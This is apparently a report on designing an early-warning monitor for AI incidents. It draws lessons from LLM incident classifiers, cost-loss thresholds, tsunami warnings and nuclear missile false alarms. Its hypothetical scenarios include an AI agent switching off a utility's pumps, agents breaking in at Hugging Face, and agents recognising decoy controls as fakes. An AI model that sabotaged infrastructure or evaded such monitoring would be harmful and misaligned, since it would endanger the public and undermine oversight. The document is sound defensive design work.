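Language models often agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* had Claude 3.5 Haiku and several human raters decide whether incidents matched a question, such as whether a self-driving car had injured someone. The average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two humans. Each topic had only three to six pairs of raters, and the paper treats the comparison as a sanity check. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a model that classified responses to AI incidents also agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

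Such results suggest that models apply written rules consistently. The results don't show how a model performs on a live stream, because the items in both studies came from incident databases, where somebody had already judged them worth recording.

Hospitals face a task closer to triage when they decide which accidents the law requires them to report. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,074 invented cases built from Minnesota's reporting rules and real accident reports. Some cases left out a crucial fact that the model could ask for, and some fell into gaps in the rules, where the right answer was "uncertain".

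| Correct verdicts | All facts given | Facts missing | Rules ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% |

When the models failed on ambiguous cases, they mostly answered "reportable", as GPT-5 did 72% of the time. Over-reporting is safer for a warning system than missing incidents, but Han and colleagues warn that it would swamp safety staff with false alarms. Early reports of AI incidents often leave out the crucial fact of whether the AI system caused the harm. Newer models may well do better, but designers should test them on incomplete and ambiguous reports, because clear reports are too easy to show which good models are better.

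### What to ask the model

The simplest prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and if the question is plain, its wording may hardly matter. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) asked a model whether an article discussed a recent disaster of a given type in a given place. Rewording the question changed precision and recall by less than one percentage point. Wording mattered more for the EU risk levels in MIT's pilot because they are legal categories that a model can't infer from ordinary usage. A model can't infer the meaning of "precursor" that way either, so the prompt needs the full definition, with its thresholds and some borderline cases.

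With a yes-or-no answer, the designer also can't see or adjust the model's threshold. If the analyst has too many flags, the designer can only rewrite the prompt and see whether the number falls. A score from 0 to 100 lets the designer rank clusters and move the cut-off. However, MIT's researchers note that models tend to give ratings within a narrow band, which makes a ranking less useful. Scores can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 repeated its classification 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. With the less consistent model, a cluster near the cut-off could pass on one run and fail on the next.

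A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 80% of items scored 80 turn out to be real. Agreement with human estimates is weaker evidence of calibration than a comparison with actual outcomes. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the chance that posts about conjunctivitis pointed to an outbreak. Its estimates had a 0.60 correlation with human raters' estimates, but a model that always gave half the human estimate would have a correlation of 1. The example monitor flags nine real precursors a year, which is far too few to check calibration at each score, so its designers should use the score to order the reading list rather than as a probability.

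The prompt should also require the model to quote the passage that supports its answer, such as the sentence saying that the agent stopped the pumps. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears word for word in the article, which catches invented details. An analyst can also read one sentence much faster than a whole story, which partly answers Kucharski's worry that checking sources would use up the time the software saves. A correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasons. In the hospital test, GPT-5.5 got 94.6% of all verdicts right but scored only 74.3 out of 100 for citing the right rules.

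A second model helps most when it does something the first did not. It can apply a more expensive test to a shorter list, as at Sentinel, or read the full text instead of a summary, as at the OECD. Asking it the same question about the same text helps less, because models share many of their mistakes, but disagreement is still informative. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents separately and treated those they could not agree on as ambiguous. The example monitor could send such clusters to a person instead of dropping them. Since the first model sets the upper limit on sensitivity, its instructions should tell it to pass on doubtful reports.

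### When a prompt goes out of date

A classifier can start to fail as the world changes. Freifeld and colleagues found it hard to keep their classifier current as new problems emerged, such as COVID-19 products and fentanyl, and as Google News altered its platform. GPHIN's analysts add new terms, such as "COVID", to their system's vocabulary to keep it up to date. A system that monitors AI incidents will need such updates more often. A prompt written to find reports of chatbots giving harmful advice might well have missed the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

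The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a new release could alter its ratings. When the OECD replaced its older software with language models in November 2024, it had to start reclassifying the incidents it had already collected. Otherwise the change of method could have looked like a change in the number of incidents. Designers can detect such shifts by rerunning the tool on the same labelled reports after every change of model or prompt, and by adding recent cases to the set.

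### The analyst's workload

At five minutes each, the example monitor's 100 flags a day would take about 58 hours to read over a seven-day week. Two full-time analysts could cover that if they did little else. If an analyst could dismiss 80 of the 100 flags after a one-minute look and spent five more minutes on each of the other 20, the daily reading would fall from 8 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, though some real precursors would probably be among the 80.

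The hours when analysts are on duty matter as much as the amount of reading. GPHIN's analysts worked from 6 am to midnight on weekdays and from 2 pm to midnight on Sundays, which left no one on duty for 38 hours every weekend. The analyst on duty found the first article about what became COVID-19 at 10:30 pm on a Monday, and if it had appeared two hours later, no one would have seen it until morning.

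The example monitor would need at least five analysts to keep one person on duty at all times, and probably six to cover holidays and illness. Each eight-hour shift would then have about 33 flags, which would take less than three hours to read, leaving time to phone a utility or look for a second source. Continuous cover therefore takes about three times as many people as reading the flags alone.

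Six analysts would share nine real precursors a year, which makes it even harder for each of them to stay alert. GPHIN's analysts can stay alert more easily because they keep roughly one article in three. The example monitor's analysts could find something to keep at a similar rate if they also recorded smaller AI incidents as they read. Those records would also supply the cases the monitor's third tier needs to detect patterns.

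## Setting the threshold: the record of tsunami warning

An analyst who doesn't dismiss a flag must then decide how to respond, usually before anyone has confirmed the report. The response might range from a phone call to switching off a service that thousands of businesses use. How likely the danger must be to justify an action depends on the expense and disruption the action would cause and the harm it would prevent.

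### The cost-loss rule

Suppose acting costs C, the loss that acting would avert is L, and the probability of that loss if nobody acts is p. Someone who acts pays C every time. Someone who doesn't act loses pL on average. Acting is therefore the better choice on average when

p > C / L

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. L counts only the damage that acting would prevent. If an attack would do $5 billion of damage and switching off a service would prevent a fifth of it, L is $1 billion.

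Against a loss of $1 billion, it takes very little evidence to justify calling in staff overnight for $20,000. The threshold is 20,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.002%. Restricting the service at a cost of $50 million makes sense only at 5%. An operator who used one threshold for both would get at least one of them wrong. At 0.002% the operator would restrict the service on the strength of reports that are almost all harmless, and at 5% would leave staff at home when they should be investigating. A warning system therefore needs several thresholds, each tied to an action:

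| Action | Cost | Probability needed, for a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the affected utility | $50 | 1 in 20 million |
| Call in staff overnight | $20,000 | 1 in 50,000 (0.002%) |
| Ask 200 utilities to check their AI agents | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Restrict the service | $50 million | 1 in 20 (5%) |

The table overstates the value of the phone call, which averts nothing unless someone acts on the answer, but the call takes so little effort that this hardly matters.

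The probability in the rule is the chance of the loss, which is lower than the chance that a signal is real. Suppose that one real precursor in 20 would lead to the $1 billion loss if nobody acted. A raw flag from the example monitor has a PPV of 0.025%, so the chance of loss is about 0.001%, not quite enough to call in staff. A flag that survives three checks with a shared mistake has a PPV of 4% and a 0.2% chance of loss, which is enough to contact the 200 utilities. A fully confirmed precursor has a 5% chance of loss, just enough to restrict the service. Before ordering anything more expensive, the operator would need evidence that the precursor was unusually dangerous, not just that it was real.

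### When the possible loss is enormous

The rule seems to break down for the worst catastrophes. If ten million people could die, and a death avoided is worth $10 million, which is in the range US agencies use, L is $100 trillion and the threshold for the $50 million restriction falls to one in two million. The probability of catastrophe given any raw flag would exceed that threshold, even if only one real precursor in 400 led to such a catastrophe. With 100 flags a day, the operator would order 100 restrictions a day, costing $1.8 trillion a year. By this reasoning, a large enough hypothetical loss can justify constant alarm.

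In practice nobody can carry out 100 restrictions a day. Recipients have an alert budget, the number of alerts they can examine properly in a given period. If they can handle 12 a year, the operator should choose the 12 signals most likely to be real, and the effective threshold is the probability that the twelfth is real. Assuming a loss ten times larger does not change which 12 rank highest.

Each false alarm can also weaken the response to the next one. Let d be the drop in the share of people who respond after a false alarm, and q the chance that a real event comes before the effect wears off. Acting then makes sense when pL exceeds C + (1 − p)dqL. For small probabilities this is roughly

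p > C / L + dq

The second term does not shrink as L grows. If each false alarm lowers response by one percentage point and there is a 10% chance of a real event in the meantime, the threshold never falls below 0.1%, however large the loss. The value of d is uncertain, and not all studies of how the public reacts to false alarms find that it is above zero.

L is often the least reliable number in the calculation. If thieves have already copied a model's weights, restricting the developer's service may prevent nothing. If a restriction has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the catastrophe, L falls from $100 trillion to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 0.5%. People who cite enormous losses tend to estimate the harm carefully but assume that the action would work.

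These replies apply to expensive actions. The possibility of an enormous loss is still a good reason to take inexpensive precautions all the time, such as keeping an analyst on duty overnight and phoning about doubtful flags.

### Why earthquake magnitude comes first and misleads

Tsunami warning centres have used tiered alerts for decades. The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011) describes four kinds of US message. A warning means that widespread flooding is imminent or expected, and an advisory means that currents or waves could endanger people in or near the water. A watch means that a threat may develop later, and an information statement usually means that there is no threat. Staff choose the first message by comparing the earthquake's magnitude with a threshold that depends on how far offshore it was. They revise the message when sea-level data arrive.

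Warning centres start with magnitude because it is the first thing they can know. Seismic waves travel more than ten times as fast as a tsunami (Bernard and Titov 2015, *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*). But a tsunami depends on how much water the seabed displaces, and magnitude measures that only indirectly. Two plates can slide sideways past each other and release a great deal of energy while displacing little water. Conversely, an 1896 earthquake that people on the Japanese coast barely felt caused a tsunami that killed 22,000 of them. About a fifth of tsunamis have a source other than an earthquake, and the US centres can't detect those caused by landslides.

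Earthquake magnitude therefore plays roughly the same role in tsunami warning as news reports do in warning of an AI catastrophe. Both are available early and correlate with the danger, but they don't measure it directly.

### Hawaii's evacuations

Three of four evacuations in Hawaii have been for non-destructive tsunamis, according to *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis* (McCreery, Weinstein and Kong, 2025), a set of training slides from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center and its UN partner. Bernard and Titov give the same proportion, 75%, as the "false alarm rate" of the Pacific system before deep-ocean sensors. They count an evacuation as a false alarm if the tsunami that followed caused no flooding, so the figure is a false alarm ratio, the share of evacuations that were false alarms.

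The best-known case came on 7 May 1986, after a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Officials evacuated Waikiki, and the state government sent all its employees home. Cars were gridlocked inside the evacuation zones when the waves arrived. More than 8,000 people were at evacuation centres on Oahu, according to a news report from the next day on the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's website. The waves were less than a foot high, according to NOAA Magazine, published by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the US centres. The state estimated the cost at about $41 million.

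Under the cost-loss rule, the 75% false-alarm ratio appears to have been tolerable. *The NTHMP Tsunameter Network*, by González, Bernard and colleagues, cites a state estimate that a needless evacuation costs $58.2 million on average, or about $68 million in 2003 dollars. The Aleutian tsunami of 1946, which struck before Hawaii had a warning system, killed 158 people there, according to McCreery and colleagues. At $10 million a life, preventing all those deaths would be worth about $1.6 billion, so an evacuation would be justified if the probability of such a tsunami were at least about 4%. About 25% of Hawaii's evacuations preceded a destructive wave. At that rate, an evacuation breaks even if it saves about 27 lives when the wave is real.

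This calculation assumes that evacuation works. In 1986 a large wave would have caught people in their cars, so L was smaller than one would estimate from the number of people at risk. Emergency managers have since told residents to stay put unless they are in a hazard zone and to walk to safety if they are, which lowers C and raises L. Despite the arithmetic, the Pacific states made fewer false alarms one of their main demands of the warning system. Designers of AI monitors should expect the same demand, because people bear the burden of every alert but rarely see the benefit.

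### What deep-ocean sensors changed

Bernard and Titov write that the 1986 evacuation influenced warning methods as much as a major tsunami would have. The following year, NOAA began a research programme that led to DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis). A recorder on the seabed senses the change in pressure as a wave passes overhead and sends the reading by sound to a buoy, which relays it by satellite. Staff use the readings to correct a computer forecast of the waves at particular towns.

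On 17 November 2003 an earthquake struck near Amchitka in the Aleutians at 06:43 UTC. NOAA's Alaska centre issued a warning for Alaska at 07:07. Between 07:50 and 08:05 a deep-ocean sensor recorded a wave of at most 2 cm, and the centre cancelled the warning at 08:12. An experimental forecast predicted a wave of 0.3 metres in Hawaii. NOAA later said the data had saved Hawaii an estimated $68 million. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004), Eddie Bernard said the first buoys cost about $10 million to develop and install, so avoiding one evacuation would have paid for them several times over.

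The buoys may not deserve all of that credit. NOAA's statement describes Hawaiian officials cancelling a warning, but González and colleagues record a warning for Alaska. Bernard and Titov say only that the forecast was used "in part" to avoid an evacuation. González and colleagues list six occasions from 2000 to 2003 when the sensors helped, but on four of them the centres issued no warning and the data only supported that decision. After the 2011 disaster in Japan, Gerard Fryer of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that DART data had not been needed to change a decision in any recent event. He credited better seismometers, which measure the very low frequencies that large earthquakes produce. He said that neither the 1986 earthquake nor one in 1994 that also led to an evacuation would prompt a warning today.

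No clean before-and-after comparison seems to exist. The 75% figure covers the years before DART, and there have been too few evacuations since then to produce a reliable ratio. One of them, in October 2012, was clearly unnecessary. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center first saw no threat to Hawaii from an earthquake off British Columbia, then changed its assessment about two hours later. Civil Beat (2012) reported that sirens sounded around 8 p.m., officials ordered evacuations, and the tsunami was barely noticeable. Avoided evacuations are harder to count, because this requires guessing what officials would have done without the data.

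Maintaining the later network of 39 buoys cost about $11 million a year, roughly what Hawaii would save by avoiding one evacuation every six years. The needless evacuations of 1986 and 1994 were eight years apart, so Hawaii's savings alone would probably not have covered the cost. But the buoys also serve many other coasts and help forecast real tsunamis. In 2011, forecasters used data from four of them to produce a flooding forecast for the Hawaiian town of Kahului six hours before the tsunami from Japan arrived.

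The sensors also have limits. The early ones sent detailed data only if a wave exceeded 3 cm. González and colleagues warned that a sensor at the edge of a tsunami's main beam could record less than that while a destructive wave passed elsewhere. Engineers therefore developed a version that the centres can query on demand, so that staff can confirm the waves are small before cancelling a warning instead of relying on the absence of a report. The National Academies point out that near the earthquake, the tsunami can reach land before the sea-level network detects it. DART therefore mostly helps distant coasts, where officials have time to wait for a reading before ordering an expensive evacuation.

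### Japan's underestimate in March 2011

Coasts close to the earthquake have to rely on the first estimate, which can be too low. On 11 March 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its highest level of warning three minutes after the earthquake. But it estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 3 to 6 metres on the most threatened coasts. The magnitude was 9.0, the waves exceeded 10 metres in many places, and about 18,000 people died or went missing.

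The agency's fast method relied on relatively short-period seismic waves, which stop getting stronger once an earthquake exceeds about magnitude 8. Bernard and Titov report that people responded to the first forecast without urgency, on a cold and snowy day, and that many never received the later, higher forecasts. The decision to warn was correct, but a resident behind a tall sea wall could reasonably have concluded that there was no need to flee a 3-metre wave.

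In March 2013 the agency changed its procedure. If an earthquake may exceed magnitude 8 and its size is still unclear, forecasters assume the largest earthquake they expect in that area and describe the waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height in metres. When they do give a height, they announce the top of a range, so an expected wave of 1 to 3 metres becomes "3 metres". Japan has also added offshore pressure sensors linked to land by cable.

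An AI monitor's first estimate of severity has a similar ceiling, because early reports describe only the victims noticed so far. If one utility reports that an agent has switched off its pumps, an analyst could assume that every utility running the same agent is exposed until evidence shows otherwise. This assumption would produce more overestimates, as Japan's rule does.

### Kamchatka and the warnings of 2026

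The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 29 July 2025 caused the first Pacific-wide tsunami since 2011. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first message within ten minutes, based on an estimated magnitude of 8.0, which implies about one sixteenth of the energy of an 8.8. It raised the estimate and updated its forecasts as data came in, calibrating them with readings from the five DART systems that triggered. Hawaii had been told to expect waves of up to 10 feet (3 metres), but the largest wave on more than 100 coastal gauges was 1.74 metres, at Kahului. Traffic jammed again after the sirens sounded, but this time the streets were clear when the waves arrived.

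Three further warnings followed in 2026:

| Earthquake | Coasts alerted | Largest wave measured there | End of the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamchatka, July 2025, magnitude 8.8 | Russia, Japan, US, Pacific islands, Ecuador, Chile | 1.74 m | Bulletins continued for 26 hours |
| Off Sanriku, Japan, April 2026, magnitude 7.4 | Northern Japan | 0.8 m | 6 hours 50 minutes after the warning |
| Southern Philippines, June 2026, magnitude 7.8 | Japan, from Ibaraki to Okinawa | About 0.2 m | Within 7 hours 45 minutes of the advisory |
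| Rat Islands, Alaska, November 2026, magnitude 7.4 | Aleutian and Pribilof Islands | None observed | 1 hour 52 minutes after the earthquake |

The times for the April event come from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*, a Japanese government account. bne IntelliNews' *Tsunami of 80cm observed at Kuji, Iwate* (2026) reported that forecasters had announced waves of up to 3 metres, and Global News reported that officials had advised more than 180,000 people to take shelter. If each of them lost $100 worth of time, the warning cost $18 million, roughly the value of two lives at $10 million each. Japan's choice to overestimate looks easy to defend on those numbers. CNA's *日本發布海嘯注意報 18萬1500人獲避難指示* (2026) reported that the June advisory began at 9:05 a.m. Xinhua's *Tsunami waves observed in Japan after powerful quake off Philippines*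 (2026) reported that over 195,000 people were urged to evacuate, for waves of about 20 cm.

The April and November earthquakes had the same reported magnitude, but one produced an 80 cm wave and the other produced no recorded wave. The November earthquake was shallow, with the plates sliding sideways, according to the US Geological Survey, cited in Inquisitr's *Alaska earthquake* (2026).

The tiers worked well at the centres that November night. Seven minutes after the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026) warned of possible danger only for coasts within 300 km. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2026) kept a warning in force for the Aleutian and Pribilof Islands and reported no threat to other US and Canadian Pacific coasts. Hawaii, which had evacuated in 1986, received only an information statement that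 required no action.

OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that Washington State staff saw the Alaskan warning and activated the state's coastal sirens before they understood which coasts the warning covered. Residents drove for high ground, and a council member in the town of Ilwaco heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. The staff had time to check. By the state's own analysis, the first waves from even a magnitude 9.2 earthquake off Alaska's Kodiak Island would take more than three hours to reach the outer coast. When the harm is hours away, spending five minutes rereading the message takes little from the time left to evacuate.

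Adding tiers also makes warnings easier to misread. Honolulu's two evacuation zones, one for ordinary tsunamis and one for extreme ones, caused some confusion in July 2025. Civil Beat (2025) reported that emergency officials were still unsure whether to refine warnings so that fewer people have to leave, because residents can easily understand a fixed map but might not understand lines that move during an emergency. An AI monitor's staff can handle four or five thresholds internally, but the people it warns probably need only two or three levels, each with one instruction.

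### Whether a small wave is a false alarm

McCreery and colleagues advise officials to avoid the term "false alarm" when a small wave follows a warning, because a tsunami did arrive. They suggest "non-destructive tsunami" instead and recommend teaching the media and the public about the limits of forecasting. A scientist at the warning centre made the same point the day after the 1986 evacuation, calling that tsunami "the real thing". After Kamchatka, Wiens, an editor at Civil Beat, argued that the danger behind such alerts is real even if the outcome is milder than the worst case.

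This is partly right. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of flooding isn't wrong when no flood comes. But a US tsunami warning means that widespread flooding is expected, and a wave less than a foot high does not fit that description. Bernard and Titov, who spent years trying to reduce such evacuations, call them false alarms. People who sat in traffic for hours lost that time whether or not the warning counts as a false alarm.

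The two sides are counting different things, and a designer can record both how often the event an alert warned of happened and how often it was severe enough to justify the action. If an AI agent switched off a utility's pumps but an operator restarted them after 20 minutes, the alert was correct on the first count and false on the second. If the first figure is high and the second is low, the monitor detects events well but overestimates their severity, and it needs a different fix from a monitor that flags events that never happened.

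### What could serve as a deep-ocean sensor for AI

For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent of DART would be a direct reading of what AI systems are doing, taken after a first report and before the harm spreads. An AI developer's logs could provide one. If a news story claimed that an agent had switched off pumps at one utility, the monitor could ask the developer how many agents built on the same model had sent shutdown commands to industrial equipment in the past day. If none had, an analyst could usually just phone the utility. If 40 had, the monitor would have good reason to warn other utilities.

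An operator without access to those logs could set up decoys, such as fake pump controls that no legitimate user has reason to touch. If an agent tried to switch them off, that would be direct evidence of the danger, and the monitor could collect it without a company's permission. But decoys would catch only agents that found them, and some agents might recognise them as fakes.

Neither source would show a monitor how much time remains. A tsunami's speed depends on the depth of the ocean, so a centre can calculate when the wave will reach each town. Nobody can do this for a fault in an AI model, which might affect every customer at once or stay in one place. Tsunami scientists can also turn a deep-ocean reading into a forecast for a particular harbour, and forecasts for eight tsunamis agreed with coastal gauges to within about 80%. No comparable model can estimate the casualties to expect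 from 40 misbehaving agents.

Countries also share DART data freely, while AI companies keep their logs private. Those logs omit models that people run on their own computers, so a reading of zero from one developer can be as misleading as a low reading from a buoy at the edge of a tsunami's beam.

Some AI harm will also happen too close to the source for any central sensor to help. Japan first addressed this problem for tsunamis with a rule that people could follow without instruments, which was to evacuate if the ground shook violently. Many residents of the coast struck in 1896 did so in 1933, when about 3,000 people died, compared with 22,000 in 1896, though the two tsunamis were not identical. A water utility could adopt a similar rule and disconnect its AI agent whenever pumps stop without explanation. If a few hours of manual operation cost $5,000 and an outage would cost $2 million,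 the threshold for disconnecting is a 0.25% chance of an outage, and the utility could act without waiting for a monitor's warning.

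## Confirming a signal before acting: the record of missile warning

Shutting down a widely used service does far more damage than disconnecting one utility's agent, so whoever orders it needs to confirm the signal first, and quickly. US missile warning crews have had to do this under severe time pressure, since a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have landed roughly half an hour later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the crews did it, based on two US senators' investigation of a pair of false alarms in June 1980.

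### Three levels of conference

When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts joined a conference call. The posts were those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed the warning data, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, along with the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. If the officers could not rule out a threat, they referred it to people with more authority.

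| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Judging whether the data showed a possible threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Working out what the threat was and ordering first steps to protect US forces | 4 |
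| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Deciding how to respond | None, then or earlier |

The officers held about seven routine calls a day, for harmless heat sources or for sensors that technicians had moved, and about two a week for possible threats (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980). Senior officers joined only every four or five months. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so the first stage's positive predictive value (PPV) was zero. These false alarms were tolerable because a display conference involved only people who were already on duty. Tolerating them let the Air Force keep its satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch.

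One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a radar's false report of a launch, caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Two followed computer faults, in November 1979 and June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers kept the alarm below that level.

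The remaining conference, in March 1980, was called over real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired from near the Kuril Islands as part of its troop training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo to the president's national security adviser, reports that SAC changed its readiness at 21:30 and the conference began at 21:32. It ended five minutes later, when the officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Odom, who was on the line, thought the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. The sensors had detected the launches correctly, and the only error was in overestimating the danger.

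### Why the crews wanted both heat and radar

The military calls the combination of heat-sensing satellites and radars "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors respond to different physical phenomena, so a single natural cause will rarely produce a false alarm in both. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it gives a radar no object to track. A radar can pick up a falling rocket body that looks like a missile, but there is no burning motor for a satellite to detect. This difference makes it reasonable to multiply the sensors' likelihood ratios.

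Confirmation takes time. The satellites were expected to detect a launch almost at once and the coastal radars to detect a submarine's missile within minutes, but the northern radars would not detect a missile from Soviet territory until several minutes after that. A submarine's missiles could also arrive in much less than half an hour. By waiting for confirmation, the crews gave up lead time to reduce the chance of a false alarm.

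Using two different sensors protects only against faults in the sensors. If one computer combines their readings into a summary, a fault in that computer can make it report an attack that neither sensor detected. This happened in 1979 and 1980.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the apparent attack matched what officers had trained for. It looked realistic because the data came from a simulation. According to the U.S. Space Force, the command had scheduled a test of new warning software that simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system. The test data somehow got into the live system.

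*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, contradicts the many accounts that blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander wrote months later that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

At least ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have commanded a war, without the president on board. Crews in missile silos received a preliminary warning. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and called the radar sites, and found no sign of missiles from either source. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the alarm, it got a separate test site for $16 million.

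### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. After that, the Pentagon's screen also showed submarine-launched missiles.

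NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were transmitting.

Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and Hart and Goldwater list three reasons:

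- The sensors themselves showed no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, as well as NORAD's analysis of it.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Only checking the sensors directly would have exposed the false alarm in both incidents. In November 1979 every command post saw the same plausible attack on its screens, so checking for odd patterns or for disagreement between screens would not have caught the error.

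The military response continued after the alarm was recognised as false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the call automatically started other preparations. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. This sent SAC another false warning of attack, and bomber crews started their engines again.

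NORAD then added a display of what it was sending and software to check that each outgoing message matched its input. It also replaced the line check with a message that contained no missile counts. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. These changes dealt with the particular fault, but in 1985 GAO found that false alarms had not stopped and that the computers at NORAD and other commands still did not process data identically.

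### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

In 1983 a Soviet officer had to judge a missile alarm based only on satellite data. This account follows *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* by Forden, a weapons specialist at MIT. The Soviet satellites looked at the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible, and the system reported several launches.

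Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker, had been told repeatedly to expect one massive strike. He refused to pass the alert on because, as he later told interviewers, nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". He was checking the alarm against a theory of how an enemy would behave. That check would have failed if the enemy had really launched five missiles, or if the clouds had produced 500 false ones. The Soviet Union apparently added satellites in a different orbit afterwards. These also sensed heat, but from an angle at which the same reflection could not cause a false alarm. A second sensor of the same type can therefore be worth having if it doesn't share the first one's weakness.

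On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Notice of the launch had gone out beforehand, but to Russian radar crews the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, sent to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case he would use to consult his military advisers in a nuclear crisis. Forden argues that Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown no larger attack on the way.

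### How close these alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the electronics had failed but the people had done their jobs. They thought moving bomber crews to their aircraft was a sensible precaution, with many more steps remaining before any attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irretrievable action.

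GAO was more worried, writing in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly a minute away from waking the president to report 2,200 missiles when his assistant phoned to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places that call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it in June 1980. The June date fits the 3 a.m. call better because the November alarm happened during the day.

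*Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) gives the strongest version of the 1983 incident, in which only Petrov's doubts stopped a Soviet launch. Forden more cautiously suggests that, whatever Petrov had reported, the Soviet command might not have wanted to start a war based on a warning from a new system. He argues that in 1995 Russia was briefly poised to launch, but also that Yeltsin had reassuring data from Russian satellites, so his evidence supports a brief alert more than a near-launch.

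The two camps are partly answering different questions. The senators asked what happened in June 1980, when no one came close to ordering an attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, asked what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a crisis at the time. The safe outcomes can't settle how dangerous the alarms were, because even if each of the four had had a 50% chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all four ended safely.

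Reversible precautions can also alarm an adversary. A few days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a secret protest that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether a false alarm in one country could set off the other's warning system, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

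### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater wanted a single commander to manage the warning system's equipment and budget, which several Air Force commands then shared. But they also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from that of responding. Both jobs would have to be done under extreme pressure, and each involves different considerations. The senators admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied whether to separate them. They had met no one who opposed the separation, but they asked for more work to test this intuition.

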